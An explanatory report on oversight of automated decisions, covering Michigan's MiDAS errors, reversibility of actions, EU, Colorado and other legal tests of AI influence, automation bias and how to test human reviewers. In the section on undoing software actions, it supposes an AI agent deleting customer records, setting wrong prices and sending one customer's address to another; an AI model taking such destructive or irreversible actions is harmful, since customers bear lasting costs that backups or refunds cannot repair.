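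The courts disagreed about how much protection the formal procedures gave, though they were answering different legal questions. The Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages because it found no other adequate remedy for the violation they alleged. In a separate case with four remaining plaintiffs, the Sixth Circuit ruled for two of the agency's supervisors. It found that the agency had sent each plaintiff a questionnaire and two notices before taking any money, and that several levels of review were available afterwards. It left open whether the notices were adequate and held only that they broke no clearly established law. An organisation checking whether its decisions can be undone in practice has to ask how many notices it sent and how many people read them in time.

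### Detection delay

During the detection delay, the time between an error and someone noticing it, debts and missed payments build up for the person affected, and a faulty system keeps making new errors that affect other people. MiDAS decided fraud cases automatically for 23 months. In that time, it made an average of about 1,500 computer-only findings a month that nobody appealed and the state later reversed. If the agency had audited a random sample after the first month and stopped the system, it could have prevented more than 30,000 of these findings.

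Even a small audit could have exposed the problem. With an error rate near 85%, a careful check of 20 random cases would have turned up 17 wrong findings on average. As with Robodebt, the checkers would have needed to know the actual wages.

Complaints were a poor warning because people had appealed only about 7% of the findings. An official who assumed that everyone else agreed with their finding could have thought the system was over 90% accurate. The queue for hearings was also hard to interpret because it had begun growing before MiDAS launched and included other kinds of dispute. It peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

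A long queue also makes it more important whether a challenge pauses the decision. Bauserman's didn't, and more than 23,000 people later made a similar complaint about pandemic benefits. They said the agency had wrongly asked them for repayment before dealing with their protests or appeals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *New date set for final hearing in pandemic-era class action against UIA* (2025). If the agency had waited, a slow review would have delayed repayment to the state instead of costing claimants money.

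### Undoing what software has done

Software offers several ways to undo an action, and each depends on how soon someone notices the problem. If a shop's AI agent deletes customer records this morning, the shop can restore last night's backup, but it loses the orders that came in since. Backups are also kept for a limited time, so a firm that keeps them for 30 days but audits its records every three months will often find an error after the last clean copy is gone.

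Version history stores each change separately, so a person can reverse one without losing the rest. Programmers use it routinely, which is a good reason to let an AI system edit code more freely than a live database. But reversing a change doesn't undo its consequences. If a shop's AI assistant sets a wrong price and 600 people order at that price, the shop still has 600 orders to sort out after it restores the old price.

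With delayed execution, the system waits before carrying out an action. Email programs that offer to "undo" a sent message usually do this by waiting some seconds before sending it. The welfare agency could give people three weeks' notice before stopping their payments, and keep paying anyone who objects until a caseworker has looked at the case. This prevents harm rather than repairing it afterwards, but only if someone examines the decision during the wait. Delaying an emergency payment could itself do harm.

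When nobody can reverse an action, a compensating action may offset it. For example, if a shop charges a customer twice, it can refund the second payment. But the refund doesn't cancel an overdraft fee that the customer's bank charged in the meantime. Compensating actions can also go wrong, as when a refund program times out, tries again and issues the refund twice.

Software can't undo some effects. If a shop's AI assistant sends one customer's address to another, the shop can delete its copy of the message but can't make the recipient forget the address. An employer who has read that a worker committed fraud may keep doubting the worker after a correction arrives. A wrong dose or an insurer's delay in approving treatment can also cause permanent bodily harm. For actions like these, the recoverable share is close to zero, so any useful check has to come before the action.

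### What researchers have tested with AI agents

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviewed research and technical documents published up to the end of August 2026. It found that the evidence that AI agents had gained new ways to act was stronger than the evidence that anyone could reliably check their work or recover from their errors. Researchers who had tested recovery and similar safeguards had often done so only in settings they could reset.

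Experimenters can reset a practice website or a simulated desktop after each attempt, so a bad action does no lasting harm. In a live bank or hospital system, other users may act on a wrong entry before anyone corrects it. Mistakes with physical equipment are even harder to undo, because restarting the program doesn't repair broken parts or restore spoiled samples.

An agent can also learn from a mistake without being able to undo it. Zhu and Cai describe Reflexion, a method that gives an agent written feedback on a failed attempt to help it do better on the next. This is useful when the agent can try again from the same starting point, but it doesn't restore a customer's order that the first attempt cancelled.

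An undo procedure could also work only some of the time, so one successful demonstration is poor evidence that it will work in an emergency. AI agents showed this weakness on τ-bench, a benchmark in the review that repeats each customer service task several times. They were much less likely to complete a task on every attempt than on a single attempt.

As a rule of thumb, Zhu and Cai propose giving agents more scope only where there is evidence of safe recovery, along with limits on authority, ways to detect failure and suitable human control. Their review is selective, so it can't show what proportion of agent studies test recovery, but it suggests that an organisation shouldn't assume its supplier has tested it.

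An organisation can run its own test on a copy of its system. Staff plant known errors of different ages, such as a deleted record from yesterday and a changed price from two months ago. Colleagues who don't know where the errors are then try to find and repair them. The organisation can measure how many errors the colleagues find, how long it takes and how much of the original data they recover. The test can't measure the effect on customers or claimants, so the organisation also has to follow up some real cases.

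### Questions to ask about a claim of reversibility

- **How many errors went uncorrected last year?** A count of successful appeals is not enough. The organisation needs an audit sample that includes decisions nobody challenged.
- **Who usually notices an error, and how long does it take?** If the answer is the person it harms, can that person see enough of the decision to know it is wrong?
- **How many people read the notice before the deadline?** If it goes to an online account, the organisation can check how many of them logged in.
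- **Does a challenge pause the decision?** If it doesn't, how much harm does the person suffer during a typical wait?
- **What evidence does the reviewer use?** A reviewer who has only the system's own data is likely to repeat its mistake.
- **When staff find one error, do they look for others like it?** They should correct those cases without waiting for more complaints.
- **How old an error can the software undo?** The limit should be longer than the usual detection delay, and staff should have tested it recently.
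- **What remains after the correction?** Staff can ask a sample of affected people six months later about debts, lost housing, health and anything else that a refund didn't repair.

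## Check whether the AI assists a decision or makes it

A person's signature on a decision is weak evidence that they made it independently of the AI system. This matters when errors are hard to undo, because an organisation can still argue that the errors aren't the system's, since the system only assists and a person decides. In Michigan, MiDAS had referred to an investigator almost 10,000 of the fraud findings that the state later reversed.

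A better test is whether the output materially influences the decision, meaning that it affects the decision's substance or outcome, regardless of who signs it. A system can do this without recommending anything.

### How an assistant can settle the outcome

The most obvious way an AI can influence a person's decision is through a score. A caseworker who opens a file marked "fraud risk: 87 out of 100" may read an ambiguous payslip as evidence of fraud, when she would have thought nothing of it in an unmarked file.

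A ranking also determines which cases get any human attention. A recruiter who receives 2,000 applications and reads the top 40 has judged only 40 people herself. The software has rejected the other 1,960, although the records will show that she drew up the shortlist.

Even a summary, which looks like the most harmless kind of help, can effectively make a decision by leaving something out. Suppose the welfare agency's system no longer stops payments itself but writes a short summary for a caseworker, who decides. One summary gives the recipient's declared income as $400 and the employer's figure as $1,100, but omits the employer's note that $700 of this was back pay for an earlier month. Almost anyone who saw only those two figures, however conscientious, would stop the payment.

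The AI's influence also varies from case to case. The same recruiter may ignore the score of a candidate whose work she knows and rely on it for a stranger at the end of the day, so calling the product an assistant doesn't settle whether it assists or decides in each case.

### The EU's four exemptions

Under the EU's AI Act, a system intended for a use on the high-risk list is exempt from the high-risk duties if it meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3). The examples in this table come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

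| Condition | A system that meets it | A system that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Labels documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Flags contradictions in an official's finished work | Checks a person's decision and offers a substantially different one |
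| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Compares officials' completed eligibility checks with earlier ones, for quality control | Infers criteria from earlier decisions and proposes a new assessment |
| It prepares for an assessment | Gives an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefit claim | Recommends how to decide the claim |

The procedural condition does not cover tasks that involve value judgements. Software may scan a visa file, sort the papers into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates, but it may not hide documents or suggest what the officer should do next. The Commission would also allow a tool that spots incomplete forms so that staff can return them. That seems generous, because an applicant whose form the tool wrongly marks as incomplete could miss a deadline without any official having considered the application.

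Improving someone's work means refining it without changing the rights or the legal or economic position of anyone it affects. Under the condition on patterns, a person may even change the original decision after the software flags it, but the software has to explain the discrepancy and the person must review what the first decision-maker considered. For preparatory tasks, the Commission distinguishes general information, such as a list of relevant laws that is the same for every similar claim, from an evaluation of the case at hand, such as a recommendation about one claimant. The Commission thinks such a recommendation plays a decisive role.

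The Commission reads all four conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also reads them in light of the Act's general requirement that an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome. But a system that meets one condition is exempt without a separate risk assessment, even if some danger remains.

#### Profiling, linked systems and human reviewers

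A system on the high-risk list can't use any of the exemptions if it profiles people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone's personal characteristics, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. This excludes most tools that score job applicants, even if the score plays only a small part in the decision. Software that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions might meet the condition on patterns, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

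A supplier might try to avoid the rules by splitting a product into modules. One could extract each applicant's job history, another could compare it with the advertisement, and a third could rank the applicants. The European Commission would treat the modules as a single system if their joint outputs materially influence decisions about individuals. It takes the same approach to AI agents that coordinate a series of linked actions, even when each action would be exempt by itself. A component stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed material into the examination of a case.

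Adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself lower a system's risk classification, although how people use the system may help show that its task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if meeting that requirement made a system no longer high-risk.

#### Who decides, and when

The provider, usually the company that develops the system, judges whether an exemption applies before putting the system on the market. It bases this judgment on the intended purpose described in its instructions and marketing. It can't rely on a disclaimer in the terms of service if its sales material promotes the use it disclaims. A customer can also take on the provider's duties, for example by turning a document sorter into a tool for ranking applicants.

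Providers must record their reasoning and, as the rules stood in May 2026, register the exempt system in an EU database. Authorities can overrule them and penalise those that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. But providers make this judgement before launch, so it can't account for how hurried staff will use the software. A provider may honestly intend a recruiter to treat the output as background information and never learn that she treats it as the decision.

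The European Commission published the draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed the high-risk duties, which leaves time to settle the details before the duties for listed uses begin on 2 December 2027.

### Colorado's presumption of influence

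Colorado puts the burden of proof on the organisation that uses the system. A state law due to take effect on 1 January 2027 covers decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. Under the law's definition, quoted in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), a system's output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending.

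The state's Attorney General adopted rules under this law on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main provision. The state presumes material influence if the system gives a person a rank, score, classification or recommendation and the organisation reviews that output before or during the decision. So an employer whose recruiter saw a score has to show that it didn't materially influence the decision.

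In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. If the manager simply hires the candidate with the highest score, the employer cannot rebut the presumption.

According to Staney, the employer can show that the decision-maker:

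- independently reviewed substantial information other than the output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to conduct that review
- had the expertise to understand the subject
- made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

Time may be the hardest of these to prove, since employers often buy such tools so that recruiters can get through applications faster. Most of the list also concerns whether the manager could have decided independently, but someone with enough time, authority and expertise may still defer to a score. In August, the Colorado Department of Law had considered two versions of the standard, one of which listed more direct evidence, a record of the person's judgement from before the output was available. The Department preferred the other version, but employers can still keep such records.

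#### How much influence is too little to count?

The two versions also differed on when an influence was too small to count. One excluded only trifling or incidental factors. The version the Department chose may exclude an output if other factors played a significantly larger role. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* supported this version and warned that the stricter one risked covering virtually any output.

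A factor with little weight can still decide a close case. Suppose an employer gives interviews 85% of the weight and an AI score 15%. Ana gets 80 for her interview and 60 from the AI, for a total of 77.0. Ben gets 78 and 90, for a total of 79.8. Ben gets the job because of his AI score, even though the interviewers preferred Ana.

Colorado's law also excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. This exempts much harmless office software, but it could also exempt the tool that left the back pay out of the welfare agency's summary, even though that omission determined the outcome. The Commission's draft is less likely to exclude such a tool, because its test is whether a component's output influences the examination of an individual case.

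#### The objections

Industry groups opposed the presumption. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued for the Chamber that it treated correlation as causation. The October draft applied the presumption only when the decision was consistent with the output. A trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion on independent grounds would still trigger it, so an accurate tool would trigger it more often than an inaccurate one. Crenshaw also thought the draft removed much of the incentive to have people review decisions.

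The point about causation is correct. A recruiter may agree with the software nine times out of ten because both assess applicants well. But a rejected applicant can't find out why they agree, whereas the employer can examine its own records and run tests. That is a good reason to make the employer prove that the recruiter's review is independent. The worry about incentives is weaker, because an employer that does no review can't rebut the presumption. It would be more serious if proving independent review cost more than complying with the law.

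The Department seems to have acted on the complaint in a way the Chamber can't have wanted. In the wording that Staney quotes, the presumption no longer depends on the decision agreeing with the output. It covers more decisions than before, and disagreement now counts as evidence for the employer.

Crenshaw also wanted the state to confirm that the law doesn't cover tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, because such tools exercise no discretion. If Colorado accepted that argument, a rule-based system like MiDAS could fall outside the law. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, objected that Colorado's threshold was far lower than California's. EPIC, which campaigns for privacy, and two other consumer groups, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, jointly asked for stronger rules instead.

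#### What the presumption leads to

The presumption determines only whether the law covers the tool, not whether anyone discriminated. If the law covers the tool, the employer must tell a rejected candidate within 30 days what part the tool played. A candidate who asks for human review must get it within 45 days, and the reviewer must not use AI to help.

For now, the state can't enforce any of this. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the law's predecessor in April 2026. Staney wrote on 3 December that a court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Even then, only the Attorney General can bring cases, and organisations get 60 days to correct a violation.

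### Where other authorities draw the line

California's privacy regulations, which also apply from 1 January 2027, cover technology only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that this means using the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

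These conditions resemble the evidence that rebuts Colorado's presumption, but they have a different effect. California's regulations don't cover the tool if a manager reads the file, considers the score and has the power to reject it, even if she follows the score every time. Colorado would start by presuming that the score influenced her.

The United Kingdom uses a test much like California's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Articles 22A to 22D to its data protection law. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. People subject to a significant decision of this kind can get information about it, give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

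In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A woman's loan application had failed after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision. If the court had accepted this, the lender could have said that it didn't know how the score worked, while SCHUFA, which did know, could have said that it had decided nothing. An employer and its software supplier could divide responsibility in the same way.

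In medicine, the line between assisting a decision and making it depends partly on whether a professional can check the reasoning. Under US law, software that gives clinicians recommendations can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinicians can independently review the basis for the recommendations and needn't rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its approach to software that offers a single recommendation instead of a list of options. It said it did not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA's test is useful to anyone buying software, because a reviewer can't check a score that comes without reasons, but passing it doesn't mean that doctors will actually review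 the reasoning.

### What happened when employers judged for themselves

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves employers to judge whether an automated hiring tool influences their decisions enough to be regulated. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain tools to get an independent bias audit, publish a summary of it and notify candidates. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces an employer's discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

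An employer can therefore stay outside the law by giving the score the same weight as the interview. However, the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would cover an employer that weights an automated score equally with its interviewers' scores. The employer would have to explain this weighting to the candidates it rejects.

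Few New York employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, since some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that their tools didn't meet the definition. Employers didn't have to publish that decision, so the researchers couldn't tell which of the others were breaking the law.

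The city's enforcement was also weak, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. City officials had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, but the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city received only two complaints about hiring tools during the audit period, which was predictable because applicants rarely know that software has scored them. Staff at the city's helpline also misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls.

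Under the EU's exemptions, a company also judges itself first, but it must record its reasons so that the authorities can inspect them. Colorado's presumption goes further, because an employer that says nothing remains covered. An organisation could copy this presumption in its own procedures by treating every score or ranking as influential until the team that wants lighter oversight proves otherwise.

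### One hiring tool under each test

Imagine that the recruiter with 2,000 applications works for a firm subject to all these laws. Her software predicts how well each applicant would do the job, scores them from 0 to 100 and lists them by score. She can open any CV and ignore any score. She reads the top 40 CVs, interviews eight people and hires one.

| Test | The 40 applicants whose CVs she reads | The 1,960 she never considers |
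|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk, because hiring is a listed use and the tool profiles people | Also high-risk |
| Colorado | Presumed influence, which the firm may rebut with records of her review | Presumed influence, with no review to rebut it |
| California | Probably not covered, because she analyses other information and can overrule the score | Probably covered, because the score alone excludes them |
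| UK | Probably meaningful human involvement | Probably none |
| SCHUFA judgment | Depends on how strongly she draws on the score | Probably an automated decision |
| New York City | Covered if the score outweighs every other criterion or overrules her | Probably covered, because the firm relies on the score alone |

The tests disagree mainly about the 40. The argument that the tool only assists is weakest for the other 1,960, who are 98% of the applicants, but the firm will naturally describe its process by talking about the 40, because the recruiter read their CVs. California's coverage may make less difference than it seems. Zweifel-Keegan notes that businesses needn't offer an opt-out or a human appeal for a tool they use solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, if it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

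California's SB 947, a 2026 law, covers automated discipline and dismissal, so it would apply only if the firm used similar scores on its existing workers. The FDA's test doesn't apply either, because it covers medical software, but this tool would fail an equivalent test if it showed the recruiter a score without an explanation.

Small design changes affect whether the software is exempt. If it only extracted job titles and dates from each CV and listed applicants in order of arrival, it would probably be exempt in both the EU and Colorado. If it condensed each CV into five lines, Colorado would probably still exclude it as a summarising tool. The EU exemption would be doubtful, and it would not apply if the summary assessed the applicant's suitability. Whichever law applied, the recruiter's decisions would depend heavily on what the software left out.

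### Hide the output and compare the decisions

An organisation can directly measure how much the software influences reviewers by hiding its output from them in some cases. It picks these cases at random, so they differ from the rest only by chance. Reviewers decide all the cases in the usual way, and the organisation compares how often their decisions match the software's in each group.

Suppose the recruiter's firm tries this on 400 applications. She agrees with the software's verdict in 88% of the 200 cases where she can see it and 62% of the 200 where she can't. The difference of 26 percentage points is the effect of seeing the verdict. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 18 to 34 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 40 cases in each group, the interval would run from about 8 to 44 points.

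The comparison also answers the Chamber's objection about causation. If she agreed in 88% of cases either way, the firm would have good evidence that she reached the same conclusions independently. Her 88% agreement rate alone could also mean that she deferred to the AI.

The staff who run the test have to hide everything the system contributes. A CV without its score still reveals the software's assessment if the software has put it at the top of the pile or highlighted the best parts. To test summaries, the staff should give some reviewers the summary and others the full file. In the welfare agency, this would show whether caseworkers who can see the employer's notes stop fewer payments.

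The firm needs a different version of this check for the applicants whose CVs nobody reads. It could draw 100 CVs at random from those 1,960, mix them with the top 40, remove the scores and ask the recruiter whom she would interview. If she picks 15 of the 100, the software is probably screening out around 290 people she would have considered worth interviewing, though the number could plausibly be from 180 to 460. She couldn't interview them all, but the software would be choosing among suitable people for her.

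Hiding the output can sometimes be dangerous, such as when software warns a doctor about a drug allergy. In that case, the doctor can record a provisional decision, see the warning and then make the final decision before the patient receives anything. This also shows which decisions changed. But people may think harder when they must commit to an answer first, or stick to it because they have written it down, so the results may understate the software's influence in ordinary work.

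A large effect could mean that the software makes decisions better or worse. To find out which, the organisation needs experts to establish the right answer in a sample of cases, without seeing the software's output or the reviewer's decision. If reviewers do better with the output visible, the organisation has a reason to keep showing it, but it should still grade the stakes and check reversibility as if the software were making the decisions.

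## Check whether the human reviewer can catch and override errors

Reviewers have to notice that an output is wrong before they can correct it, which is much harder than providing a button to change it. An organisation that accepts that its software influences decisions may still argue that a person can override the software, but if it has never tested its reviewers, it doesn't know how often they notice errors.

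### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the welfare agency now requires a caseworker to approve each stop in payments before it takes effect. AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a guide from Spain's data protection authority, lists the conditions for a check like this to work. By those criteria, the caseworker needs:

- enough time to read each file
- information beyond the system's output, such as the recipient's payslips
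- the skill to judge the case, and training in how the system goes wrong
- authority to change the result
- freedom to disagree without suffering for it
- a chance to act before the payment stops.

A competent, well-equipped reviewer may still correct nothing if they don't have enough time. The AEPD gives the example of a person who has to check 100 reports of 100 pages each every day. Over eight hours, that means reading about 21 pages a minute.

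Even without threats or targets, reviewers may side with their employer. The EDPS describes a 2025 experiment by the European Commission's research centre on 1,400 hiring and lending professionals. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Reviewers like these might catch a loan that would lose the bank money but miss an unfair refusal.

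### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

The US health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx to check whether the diagnosis on a claim matches certain tests and procedures. Cigna pays matching claims automatically and sends the rest to a doctor. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused 300,000 of these claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal spreadsheets obtained by the news organisation ProPublica. A former Cigna doctor said "We literally click and submit" and that 50 claims took ten seconds, as quoted in the Becker's article *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

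Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", according to ProPublica. Cigna (2023) said the process speeds up payment and covers a small number of relatively cheap procedures. Cigna also says that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way, that the denials are less than 1% of all its claims, and that the technology only matches codes and doesn't use AI. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, Cigna says a doctor reviews each mismatched claim individually, with no more than 50 sent at a time. Responding to a class action, Cigna added that the process never denies care because patients have already had the treatment, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Cigna hit with class action alleging it used an algorithm*.

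Most of this reply concerns how much harm a denial does, and small stakes might well justify a light check, but it doesn't explain what the doctor adds. In 1.2 seconds, a doctor can confirm that two codes don't match, which the software has already found, but can't find out why the patient had the test. The doctor needs more time if the decision takes medical judgement, and Cigna doesn't need a doctor at all if a mismatch is enough to refuse payment.

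### Why people miss a machine's errors

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge explained why monitoring a machine is hard even for a conscientious person with plenty of time. The operator can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, so she can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", in a passage the EDPS quotes. The operator also gets less practice as the machine does more of the work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this argument to current AI systems and argue that the more a system can do, the less prepared its human overseer is to step in when it fails.

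Rare errors are also tiring to look for, because it is hard to keep reading carefully when almost every file is fine. If 2% of the welfare system's proposed stops are wrong and a caseworker reviews 25 a day, she sees about one wrong stop in every 50 files, or one every two days.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Green (2021) explains in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that it can lead people to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. For example, a caseworker might approve a wrong decision to stop payments, or miss an obvious underpayment because no alert appeared. Anchoring adds to the problem because people are more likely to agree with a system if they see its answer before forming their own.

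Researchers have measured both kinds of mistake in breast screening: following a wrong AI suggestion and overlooking a cancer that the AI missed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 80% to 20%. Among the most experienced, it fell from 82% to 46%. In a separate study, ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI prompts.

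These percentages don't apply directly to hospitals. The researchers included errors far more often than they occur in clinical use, and in the first experiment no patient's treatment depended on the answer. But the results make it hard to believe that expertise alone is enough for a reviewer to catch errors.

Training may not be enough either. Sánchez also describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some received advice with serious errors planted in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

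People defer to other people too. In another experiment, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by about the same amount whether they thought it came from a human expert or from AI. When an agency adds a second caseworker as a safeguard, she may simply accept her colleague's decision if she sees it first. The EDPS describes an alternative in which two people assess the case at the same time without knowing each other's answers.

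### When review lowers accuracy

A reviewer can also make results worse by changing correct outputs. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, the combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

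The result depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, people scored 81% at identifying birds, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, though they didn't test this. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

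The AI systems in those experiments were much weaker than today's, so human review may now lower accuracy in more tasks than it did then. Signs of this had already appeared with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

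A reviewer can still be worth having even if she lowers average accuracy. Suppose a caseworker rejects 30 correct proposals, each of which would have saved the agency $50, but also rejects two wrong ones that would have led to evictions. She has made the decisions less accurate but probably done more good than harm. An organisation should therefore find out which errors its reviewers catch as well as how many.

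### The child-welfare staff who caught wrong scores

The best evidence that review can work comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. If the tool scored the risk that a child would have to leave home at 18 or higher, staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. The county later discovered that the tool had been using some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real records, so some scores were wrong.

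*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen in 11,802 reports. Staff investigated 66% of all cases the tool marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases shown with scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were often right, since more than half of the underrated cases they investigated later received services, compared with 15% of the others.

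De-Arteaga and colleagues think three things helped staff catch the tool's errors. Staff could look up the original records, which were correct even when the tool had read them wrongly. They had time to do so, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study looked back at past cases, so it can't show how much each of these mattered. Most of the wrong scores were also only slightly off.

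The welfare agency's caseworkers would lack the first advantage if they saw only the income records that the system had already compared.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

New staff can't learn the job as it was done before the software, and experienced staff may get out of practice. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for bowel growths that could become cancer, and AI can highlight suspicious spots on the screen.

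In *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a tool. They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, 795 in the three months before the tool was introduced and 648 in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, according to Sánchez. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. A change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall, because patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods.

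A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The trial measured how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more. The six experienced doctors did so in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be chance. The rate rose for three of them and fell for the other three.

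The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for their other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after AI use ends. Organisations whose reviewers use AI every day would still face the risk. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a real decline. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%.

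An organisation can measure this in its own staff. The welfare agency could have each caseworker decide a few cases a month without the system and compare her accuracy with the year before. This would also keep her in practice.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Organisations often report how many outputs their reviewers change. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers accepted its assessment in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. That figure doesn't show whether the officers agreed because the system was usually right or because they had stopped thinking about its assessments.

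A falling override rate is just as hard to interpret, because the software may have improved or the reviewers may have given up. Mitchell and colleagues suggest also tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers ask for more information. If caseworkers spend no longer on complicated files than on simple ones, they probably aren't reading the files. But a slow reviewer can still miss an error, so the agency also needs to test whether its caseworkers find errors it already knows about.

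#### Planting known errors

Airports already test screeners this way. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage at unpredictable moments, then tells the screener whether they spotted each one. The welfare agency could do the same with old cases that an appeal or audit has shown to be wrong, such as the recipient whose extra income was back pay. It would change the names and dates and mix the cases into the caseworkers' normal queue.

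Suppose caseworkers at each of two agencies review 1,000 proposed stops and override 10, all correctly. Each agency also plants 50 errors, which it leaves out of the override rate.

| | First agency | Second agency |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed stops | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overrides | 10 (1%) | 10 (1%) |
| Planted errors caught | 42 of 50 (84%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Estimated wrong proposals (overrides ÷ catch rate) | 12 | 100 |
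| Estimated wrong stops that go through | 2 | 90 |

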